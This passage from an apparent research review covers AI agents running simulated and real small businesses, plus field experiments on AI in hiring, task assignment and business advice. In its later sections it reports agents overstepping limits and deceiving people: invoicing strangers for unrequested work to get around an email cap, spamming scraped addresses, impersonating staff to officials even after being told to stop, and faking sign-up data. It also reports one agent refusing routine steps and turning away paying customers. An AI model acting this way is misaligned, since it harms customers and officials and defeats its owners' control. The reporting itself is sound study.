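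GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. The best agents keep working at a steady pace all year and get good prices from their suppliers.

The developers estimate that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra earns. If agents' earnings on the test keep rising by $822 a month, they will take almost five more years to reach that level. A linear projection is unreliable over such a long period, however, and one better method of finding suppliers could raise earnings quickly. The Princeton team didn't run GPT-6 Astra on its own test, so the scores for NovaMind may already understate what agents can do.

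Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, which makes conversations realistic, but the Princeton test's team objects that an agent can win a better deal by making promises no real supplier would believe. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by setting every price by fixed rules and using a language model only to put the decision into words.

### How far the results carry over

A model that manages one simulated company well may not manage another well. This table shows each model's final money as a multiple of its starting money. The first column shows the best of three runs, and the others show the average of five.

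| Model | NovaMind | E-Commerce Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.6 | 8.1 | about 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 14.3 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 2.6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.03 | 7.0 | 15 |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the four with the vending machine but lost 93% of its money in the software company. A vending machine business can grow by repeating what worked last week, while NovaMind, the software company, has to spend heavily on customers who pay much later. Since results differ this much between simulations, a high score in one may not predict success in a real firm. This difference also counts against the hope that a model good at running one business could take over almost any other, as Critch's fully general tech company would have to.

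The simulations test planning and allocation thoroughly but cover some other management functions much less well. NovaMind has no staff who might ignore instructions, as one of the crews in Lee and colleagues' interviews did, and no board that might lose patience with its chief executive. Its designers reduced the product to a single measure of quality because they had found no reliable way to judge new product ideas. They also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising to keep down the cost of a run. An agent therefore can't win by inventing something people didn't know they wanted, or fail by breaking the law or losing the trust of its staff.

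The rules also stay the same. Demand shifts and rivals catch up, but always according to equations the designers wrote in advance. In a real market, a government can ban a product, and customers can decide they dislike buying from an AI. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated economy leaves out events such as a complete freeze in lending. A fixed program looks strongest in this kind of world, because the program's designers could have planned for everything that happens.

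Most of these tests also pit the agent against scripted rivals. Andon Labs runs a version called Vending-Bench Arena in which several agents manage machines at the same location, and price wars break out. This is closer to an economy in which every company can rent a good AI manager. Customers may get most of the benefit in such an economy, as with the two supermarket chains that have the same ordering system.

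None of this tests whether an advantage compounds in the way a company-level intelligence explosion requires. NovaMind can spend its profits on a better product, but the same model runs it from day 1 to day 500. To test this, researchers would have to let the agent buy more computing power for its own decisions, or pay to train its successor, and see whether the companies that did so pulled further ahead each year.

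## Small real businesses run by AI agents

Since 2025, several companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses that sell to real people. The agents plan, buy, set prices and sometimes hire. A real business also has to find its customers, whereas a simulation generates them from its designers' equations. These businesses are tiny, and most of the results come from the companies running the trials.

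### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web and keep notes, and it emailed Andon Labs when the shop needed restocking. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

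Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It was much worse at selling. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get one for free. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then resumed them within days.

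For about a day, Claudius also seemed to believe it was a person, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic couldn't explain the episode. The company concluded it wouldn't hire Claudius, but it expected better tools and models to fix many of the failures and thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports what happened when it tried those fixes. Claudius got newer models, software for tracking customers and orders, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made it research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

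Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. But it made many changes over the same months, and its employees were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so the profits are hard to attribute to any one cause. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the profits account for the cost of running the models or of the labor to stock the shelves.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, but this probably didn't help. The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also made a $64 subtraction error in a message about its quarterly target, and on some nights it chatted with Claudius until morning about "eternal transcendence".

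Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. This fits Ide and Talamàs's theory, in which no firm would pair an AI supervisor with identical AI workers. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, apparently because it had a separate job. This suggests that a firm made of copies, like Patel's, may benefit more from dividing the work than from adding managers.

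People still did much of the managing. Claudius had to check with someone before every purchase, and staff more than once stopped it from breaking the law. It nearly agreed to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract that the United States banned in 1958. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

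### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in April 2026. For the first, Andon Market in San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna also watches the shop through security cameras. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

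In August, Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, after they were late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then forgotten it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

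The shop has made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found in September that $60,000 of the $100,000 remained. Revenue was far below the token cost, which is what the model's developer charges for the text the model reads and writes. At the same average rate of loss, the money would last another seven or eight months, but later losses will probably be smaller because the early ones included the cost of opening.

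It is also unclear how much of the managing Luna does. Felix Carson, a clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to look in the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop floor. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a stray coaster and asked him to pick it up. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

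In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If he is right, the company might sensibly keep the shop open at a loss, so its survival would be little evidence of how well Luna runs it. Luna's post after 13 days, *On Running a Real Business*, reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club, but cautioned that novelty brings people in only once.

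The second business is a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, while human baristas make the coffee. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that hands purchasing, customer messages and logistics to subagents. To hire a barista, it advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without help.

AP (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000. Much of the budget had gone on setting up. The café still wasn't profitable by November, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On most days customers made fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the revenue.

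That may not be expensive for a manager. If nine customers spend $10 each, the café takes in $90, and a human manager would probably cost more than that for a day's work. The café has too few customers to pay for either an AI or a human manager. Andon Labs told PYMNTS, a payments news site, that it regards the café as a way to find out how agents fail, not as a commercial venture.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

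In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering outsiders early access to Pion, the platform on which it runs these businesses. It then used Pion for a more systematic test, MMM-Bench, and published the results in December as *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours from November 30.

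In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had to come up with the businesses themselves. Each business received, among other things, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and the ability to create subagents. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. A business also couldn't sell anything that customers could get by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs intended the agents to manage without human help, but GPT-6.2 Astra sent 21 requests for it.

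All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. The spending figures below are each model's losses plus its revenue. They exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18 and $254 | $95 and $503 | $130 and $311 |
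| Total spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Revenue per dollar spent | 0 | 41 cents | 9 cents |

All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it had the smallest average loss, although it sold nothing. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf, and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

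Profit is a reasonable measure, but Andon Labs measured it too soon, after 77 hours. Nearly every new business goes through a period when each dollar it spends brings back less than a dollar, and during that period the company that spends least scores best. Even the most successful agent-run company in CEO-Bench lost cash in its first month, so at 77 hours it would probably have ranked below a company that did nothing.

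Holding back can be good management if the business is hopeless. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, relays Andon Labs' comment that GPT-6.2 Astra based its conclusion more on pessimism than on data. Claude Fable 5.2 at least learned that builders would pay about $79 for a report on whether a building meets the energy code. An owner with more money to invest might well prefer the agent that found some customers, even though it lost $203 and the other lost only $89.

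Five businesses per model are also too few for a reliable ranking. The average losses of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by about $113, which is only 1.3 times the standard error, a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance. One business, which printed funeral programmes, accounts for half of Claude Fable 5.2's losses. GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage over Gemini 4 Neon is clearer, at about three standard errors, though it mostly reflects how little GPT-6.2 Astra spent.

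In just over three days, a business can't build reviews, repeat customers or a place in search results, but it still pays many of its starting costs. The run also fell in the weeks before Christmas, which helps some products and hurts others.

Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Claude Fable 5.2's results partly support this. About 1.7% of the clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same prices and spending, its revenue would have been about $1,640, just short of the $1,711 it spent. However, it would also have had to cover its computing costs, and a three-day-old website might not match the sales rate of an established one.

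### Bottleneck Labs and Skyfall AI

Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages. Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents with real money, gave its agents fewer limits. In July 2026, it put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours. It gave the agent $350 and its own computer, and told it to grow the business as much as possible.

GutCheck gained five users but earned no revenue. The agent made some legitimate improvements to the app, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. As the deadline approached, it paid $99.50 for 50 testers to raise the number of users, and set up the offer to encourage them to buy the app. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* puts the total loss at $447, most of which was presumably the cost of running the model.

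Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes the second trial, in which seven models each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The models sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and advertised a CV-rewriting service to them. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day.

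Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's software for faults. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it switched to invoices, which the payment company Stripe would deliver by email. It billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't requested and it hadn't done. It considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 billed another $81 the same way. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

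The lack of revenue is very weak evidence that nobody wanted what the agents were selling, because all seven businesses together attracted only 11 genuine visitors. Even if 4% of visitors had bought something, the expected number of sales would have been less than one. The trial does show that the agents couldn't attract people.

Skyfall AI bought three small online businesses that already had customers instead of starting from nothing. Its system, Steve-001, is a network of agents that runs them, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports results the company supplied in November. One business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge.

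The first business's growth is the most encouraging result in any of these trials, but it is a single case and measures revenue rather than profit. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the starting revenue. If the business took in $1,000 a month before, it would now take in $2,277, and one or two new customers might account for the whole increase.

Stanciuc also gives an example of agents improving how they work together. During a routine website update, a growth agent assigned the job to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth because one lacked the access it needed. Steve-001 then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. This is a small example of a company improving its own management, though it doesn't show that later improvements will come any faster.

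Bottleneck Labs and Skyfall AI both reported on their own tests, and neither used a comparison group. Bottleneck Labs published the full record of what its seven agents did, so outsiders can check its account. Skyfall AI has an interest in its system looking good.

Skyfall AI could have bought 20 similar businesses and randomly assigned ten to its agents and ten to human managers, with the same budget for each group. New owners often advertise more or raise prices that the old owner had neglected, so a business may grow after a sale whether agents or people run it. If the businesses under human managers had grown by 60%, only growth beyond that would count in the agents' favour. The comparison could also help the agents, since a 3% decline would be a good result if similar businesses shrank by 20%. For Bottleneck Labs, the obvious comparison is with people given $300 and three days, many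 of whom would also earn nothing.

### What went wrong, by type of work

Finding customers was the most common difficulty. All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google's advertising service, which agents could pay to use. Other routes often depend on websites that try to block bots. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and it had trouble signing in to Apple's and Meta's advertising services. Its most promising attempt was to write to the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. He gave it permission to promote the app on the group's forum, and when a bot check blocked it, he agreed to post the message himself.

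Part of this difficulty may therefore disappear if websites start to admit agents, even if the agents' judgment doesn't improve. Bot checks also help explain why good results in simulations haven't carried over to real businesses, since an agent in Vending-Bench 2 can make thousands of dollars without having to pass one.

Pricing looks easier to fix. Claudius stopped selling at a loss once it could see its costs and had to check them. But deadlines may cause a different kind of mistake. In its last 12 hours with GutCheck, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the price six times, starting with a sensible offer of $4.99 a year and ending by giving the app away. This may be partly a product of the test, since a company with years ahead of it has less reason to rush price changes.

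The agents differed a lot in honesty. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees because it thought officials would answer a person faster. After someone told it to stop, it wrote again under a different colleague's name. Owners are responsible for what their company tells officials and customers, so an agent like this needs supervision even if it makes money. GPT-6.2 Astra avoided such risks by refusing even to accept terms of service, so people had to do more of the work.

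Agents also had trouble sticking with a task. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, nearly all the agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one, called Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight. Waiting for replies is reasonable, but a business with no customers has other work to do. Luna and Claudius stayed active but lost track of their own decisions, much as the agents in E-Commerce Bench failed to use what they had learned about suppliers. A weekly reminder to review the attendance policy would probably have helped Luna more than a smarter model would.

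Several agents were poor at judging when to spend. Luna ordered too many candles, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports. Mona bought 120 eggs for a Stockholm café that had no stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff warned that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the eggs and on the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona ordered for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

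The mistakes in MMM-Bench were less obvious. If 1.7% of clicks lead to a sale, a business needs about 59 clicks to make one. It could spend up to $1.34 a click advertising the $79 energy-code reports, and up to $2.87 a click advertising the $169 funeral programmes, without spending more than the sales brought in. Claude Fable 5.2's other five sales brought in only about $9 each, enough to cover 15 cents a click. An agent could have calculated this before buying any advertising, and might then have dropped its cheapest products or charged more for them.

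Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had $300 each and spent about $360 in total on their businesses. Running the models cost around $2,800, or $400 per agent.

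## Field experiments on AI in management decisions

None of the trials of agent-run businesses compared the agents with people doing the same job. In field experiments, which do make that kind of comparison, researchers randomly choose which job applicants, workers or firms get the AI, leave the rest with the usual arrangement, and compare the results. If the groups are large enough, luck and talent mostly even out between them, so any difference in results is probably due to the AI.

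In some of these experiments, software takes over one task or decision from managers, such as interviewing applicants or assigning cases. In others, people who run a business get help from AI and are free to ignore it.

### Job interviews by AI

In the spring of 2025, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions had an AI voice agent interview applicants for call-centre jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly divided 67,056 applications into three groups, with 40,103 sent to the AI, 13,557 sent to human recruiters, and 13,396 whose applicants could choose between the two (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI in Firms*).

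The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a test of their English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
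|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Accepted it | 81 | 90 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

With the AI, the firm ended up with about eight more employees per 1,000 applications. Of those who started work, 82% in each group were still there after a month, so the gain came from extra offers and from more people starting work after accepting one.

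The firm's recruiters had not expected these results. When the firm asked them to predict them, only 15% thought the AI would lead to more offers, and 48% thought its hires would be less likely to stay.

The transcripts suggest that the AI was more thorough than the recruiters. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of theirs. Applicants interviewed by the AI also showed more of the speech patterns that were associated with offers in the recruiters' interviews. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that applicants in a fluent conversation can be rewarded for a way of talking that has nothing to do with the job.

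Recruiters may also have been more generous to people they hadn't met. They gave the lowest marks less often to interviews the AI had conducted, although they then relied less on those marks and more on the English test. Lower standards would probably have led more of the new employees to leave or fail, but retention was the same, and the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* reports no fall in their productivity.

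About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. Most applicants were still happy with the AI, and 78% of those who could choose picked it over a person, perhaps because it was available at any hour. Applicants who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a person.

Hiring did not get faster. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start work, the median wait between interview and decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. A recruiter who has just interviewed someone can decide quickly, but one who hasn't must first go through the recording or transcript. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. The step that people still did limited the speed of the process, as it did in the bakery chain's trial of a new loaf.

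The savings depend on recruiters' wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview in a low-wage country costs $2.48 with a recruiter and $1.30 with a cheap AI service. If the firm pays $10,000 to set up the AI, it breaks even after about 8,500 interviews. It would never break even with the most expensive AI service they considered, which costs $3.03 per interview. Where a recruiter's interview costs $6.37, the firm would break even with that service after about 3,000 interviews. These estimates leave out any extra time recruiters spend reviewing.

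PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there, so a replication by researchers with no ties to the firm would be valuable.

### When managers overrule the software

Drexler expected senior people to keep the final say over AI, but Ngo doubted they would. The outcome depends partly on how often they improve a decision by overruling the software. There is no good record of this for chief executives, but there is some evidence from lower levels of the company.

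In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could still hire whomever they wanted. Among managers with similar applicants, those who seemed to go against the test more often hired worse employees on average.

*Discretion in Hiring* was a natural experiment, meaning that the researchers used a change they didn't arrange. According to an earlier version of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, making it possible to compare locations that already had it with those that didn't. But the researchers didn't randomly assign managers to overrule the test, so those who often did may also have been worse at training or keeping employees.

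Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, ran an experiment at a car parts retailer that had software for making decisions from its data. They tested what happened when merchants, the managers responsible for products, could change those decisions. Overall, the merchants' changes significantly reduced profit.

The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products. This is probably because a new part has little sales history for the software to use, while a merchant may know that more and more garages are asking for it.

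The best policy may therefore be to let merchants overrule the system only on certain decisions. Suppose they lose the company $3 on each of 80 old parts whose orders they change, and gain it $5 on each of 20 new ones, for a net loss of $140. Banning all changes would save the company that $140, but banning them only for old parts would save it $240.

This pattern is a problem for the idea of a company that can enter almost any industry, because every product in an unfamiliar industry would be new to the company. However, the retailer's software predates today's language models. A modern agent could read trade magazines and customers' emails, so it might know some of what only the merchants knew then. Nobody has repeated the experiment with such an agent.

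### Who gets which task

Managers also assign tasks, and software that does this instead can affect output in two ways. It may match tasks to people better or worse than a manager would, and people may work differently because they know that software assigns their tasks.

In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai and colleagues (2022) isolated the second effect in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers collect products from shelves according to lists. A randomly chosen half of the workers got their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half got theirs from a person. The same rule actually determined both groups' lists.

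Workers who thought an algorithm had assigned their lists rated the process about one standard deviation fairer, so the average worker in that group rated it fairer than roughly five-sixths of the other group did. They also picked products 16% to 18% more efficiently. The experiment was small, with 50 workers over 15 days in 2019 (Olin Blog, Washington University in St. Louis, 2021), but Bai and colleagues got similar results with other warehouse workers.

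Since the lists followed the same rule, the gain came from what workers believed about their boss, not from better decisions. Perhaps they no longer suspected favouritism. A company might get some of the same benefit by publishing the rule its human managers follow.

Employees can also react badly to AI management. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment in which a company used AI to assess employees' performance and suggest improvements. Better feedback made the employees more productive, but telling them it came from AI made them less productive. Workers may welcome an impartial machine for assigning tasks but resent being judged by one, although two experiments at different companies can't establish that. If they do, monitoring would be harder to automate than task allocation, even with software equally good at both.

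In a 2023 experiment in Peru, managers did better than an algorithm at assigning legal cases to analysts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place at OEFA, the agency that enforces Peru's environmental laws. OEFA's legal analysts prepare cases against companies, and a case lapses if it takes too long. The algorithm assigned 833 cases to 56 analysts, while managers assigned 572 similar cases to 39 others. The analysts did the legal work in both groups.

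The algorithm used each case's complexity and deadline, the time each stage should take, and how much work an analyst could handle. OEFA generated many possible allocations and chose the one with the highest projected output. By the end of the year, analysts had finished about 40% of cases. Those who got their cases from the algorithm were five percentage points less likely to finish one on time, a difference of about 42 of their 833 cases. Fines and appeals hardly differed between the two groups, so analysts who got their cases from managers don't seem to have rushed.

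Ferreira and Cermeño León think that managers gave the complex cases to experienced analysts, and that the algorithm stopped this from happening. That can cause missed deadlines. Suppose a simple case takes any analyst one week, while a complex case takes an experienced analyst two weeks and a new one five. There are two cases of each kind, all due in five weeks. If a manager gives both complex cases to the experienced analyst and both simple ones to the new analyst, all four are finished in four weeks. If each analyst gets one of each kind, the new analyst needs six weeks and misses a deadline.

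The algorithm had little chance of doing this task well. OEFA ran it in June, before it had hired 34 of the 104 analysts it was planning for. The algorithm also had no data on how well people wrote or coped with pressure, which team leaders knew from working with them. The experiment gave managers a further advantage by leaving them fewer analysts to consider than usual.

The result is also statistically weak. If the algorithm made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time. The estimate is even less certain without adjusting for differences between analysts and cases. The result is stronger evidence against this algorithm than against automated assignment in general.

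In the same experiment, software also showed analysts a suggested date for finishing each stage of some randomly chosen cases. This raised the share of cases they finished on time by about four percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. The software seems to have been more useful for planning analysts' time than for choosing who should handle a case.

Software did well at interviewing and at managing mature products, where tasks recur and the company soon learns the results. It did worse when its data lacked important facts. Such facts are missing for most decisions about what a company should do next, and people have kept control in experiments on those decisions.

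### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Small-business owners make nearly every management decision themselves and seldom have anyone to ask for advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI advice would help 640 of them in Kenya. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants, and the median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

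About half the owners got free access to an adviser on WhatsApp, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually answered a question with three to five practical suggestions. The others got a business guide, so that both groups received some help, but almost nobody seems to have used it. Over the next two months, the researchers asked all the owners several times about their revenue and profit.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But according to the published version in *Management Science*, the AI made businesses that had been performing below the median before the trial do nearly 10% worse, and it may have made those above the median do more than 15% better. The gain is less certain because results vary more among the stronger businesses.

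The two groups had used the adviser in much the same way:

| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages sent to the AI | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Average suggestions received | 21.5 | 25.6 |
| Average length of a reply | 168 words | 166 words |
| Effect on revenue and profit | Nearly 10% lower | Possibly over 15% higher |

The groups also asked about similar subjects and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to tell the groups apart by their questions, and it did no better than guessing.

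The owners differed in which suggestions they followed. When describing recent changes to their business, 39% of the weaker owners without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Advice to discount or advertise is easy to follow and often wrong. If a kiosk buys a drink for 80 cents and sells it for $1, a 10% discount halves its profit on each drink, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount.

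The stronger owners more often found advice that suited their own business. One got advice on other sources of power during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Otis and colleagues found these patterns by searching the owners' descriptions after the trial, so the patterns are less reliable than the main result, which the team had planned to test from the start.

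In Ide and Talamàs's theory, AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, but the opposite happened in Kenya. The theory assumes that a problem has an answer, which the adviser either knows or doesn't. But a shop owner who asks how to earn more gets five reasonable answers, and choosing among them takes the judgment the owner was short of.

The Kenyan results also complicate the evidence on overruling software. Hiring managers did worse when they departed from the software's recommendation, whereas the weaker Kenyan owners did worse after following some of GPT-4's suggestions. The hiring test gave a definite recommendation based on data about many earlier employees, while GPT-4 offered several suggestions and had no information about a business beyond what its owner had typed.

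The model, GPT-4, is also very old by 2026 standards. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and the trial ran from May to November that year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before. A current agent with access to a kiosk's accounts could work out what a discount would cost before suggesting one. This may help a great deal, as cost checks did with Claudius's prices. It would not help with facts that accounts don't record, such as which neighbours are about to move away.

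### Startups and the mapping problem

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, argue that companies differ in how well they solve the "mapping problem" of finding where and how AI creates value in their own work. Similar companies may therefore get different results from AI, even though many had access to the same leading models by 2026.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received access to leading AI models, credit to use them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of companies that had reorganised their work, teams and business models around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Since both groups had the tools, the experiment tested the effect of managers knowing where to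 use them.

Startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other startups, especially in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They didn't want to hire more people than the others did, and their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower.

One startup built a system that classified jobs, checked that they complied with the rules and worked out what to bid for them. It went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers in ten weeks without hiring any technical staff. Another, a field services company, rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a chain of AI modules. This comes close to automating a whole layer of administration, but the founders decided whether and how to do it.

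The revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of firms, so the revenue figure doesn't show what a typical startup gained. If nine startups earned $1,000 each and a tenth earned $11,000, their total would be $20,000. If the tenth earned $29,000 instead, the total would be $38,000, or 1.9 times as much, although the other nine had gained nothing. The actual gains were somewhat less concentrated than this, since more of the startups won customers. Still, a founder who sees the case studies shouldn't expect revenue to nearly double.

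A few startups with very high revenue could also account for much of this difference in averages if they happened to land in one group. A single extraordinary firm can't affect the increases in AI uses and completed tasks as much.

Unlike in Kenya, the results don't show that the best firms gained most, because a startup can end up in the top 10% without having begun there. thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the paper, points out that startups with more customers or revenue at the outset didn't benefit more. The case studies seem to have led some startups to a big success that nobody could have predicted from their earlier results. This would make sense if each new use of AI usually brought a small gain and occasionally a large one, because firms that tried more uses would then get large gains more often.

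Evidence from a much larger business also suggests that it matters where a company uses AI. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, by Fang, Yuan and colleagues, reports on experiments at an international online retailer that added generative AI to seven parts of its service to customers in 2023 and 2024. Sales rose by between 0% and 16.3% depending on the part, so a manager who started with the least useful one might have concluded that AI doesn't work.

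The startup experiment is the best evidence so far that companies do better when they reorganise around AI. It provides much less evidence about whether one company could keep such an advantage, and in one respect it suggests that a company couldn't, because the startups gained by learning what other companies had done. Some case studies were enough to produce this spillover. A company that finds an excellent use for AI may therefore lose its lead as soon as someone writes about it, unless the use also depends on data or customers that others can't get.

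Managers may also prefer not to use AI even where they know it would help. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain watched one of several short videos. Those who saw evidence that AI displaces workers became 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt or promote it. Evidence that AI raises productivity had no significant effect on average.

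The experiment measured what managers said they would do, and a video's influence may fade within days. But if the reluctance lasts, it would slow the process in Critch's darker scenarios, in which competition overcomes such reluctance. Startup founders may be less reluctant because they have few employees to displace and their own money at stake. Results from startups may therefore overstate how quickly an established company would change.

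### Experiments on overall direction

In both the Kenyan and the startup experiments, people chose the company's direction, and AI made suggestions or did part of the work. No experiment has yet randomly assigned some companies to be run by AI and others by people.

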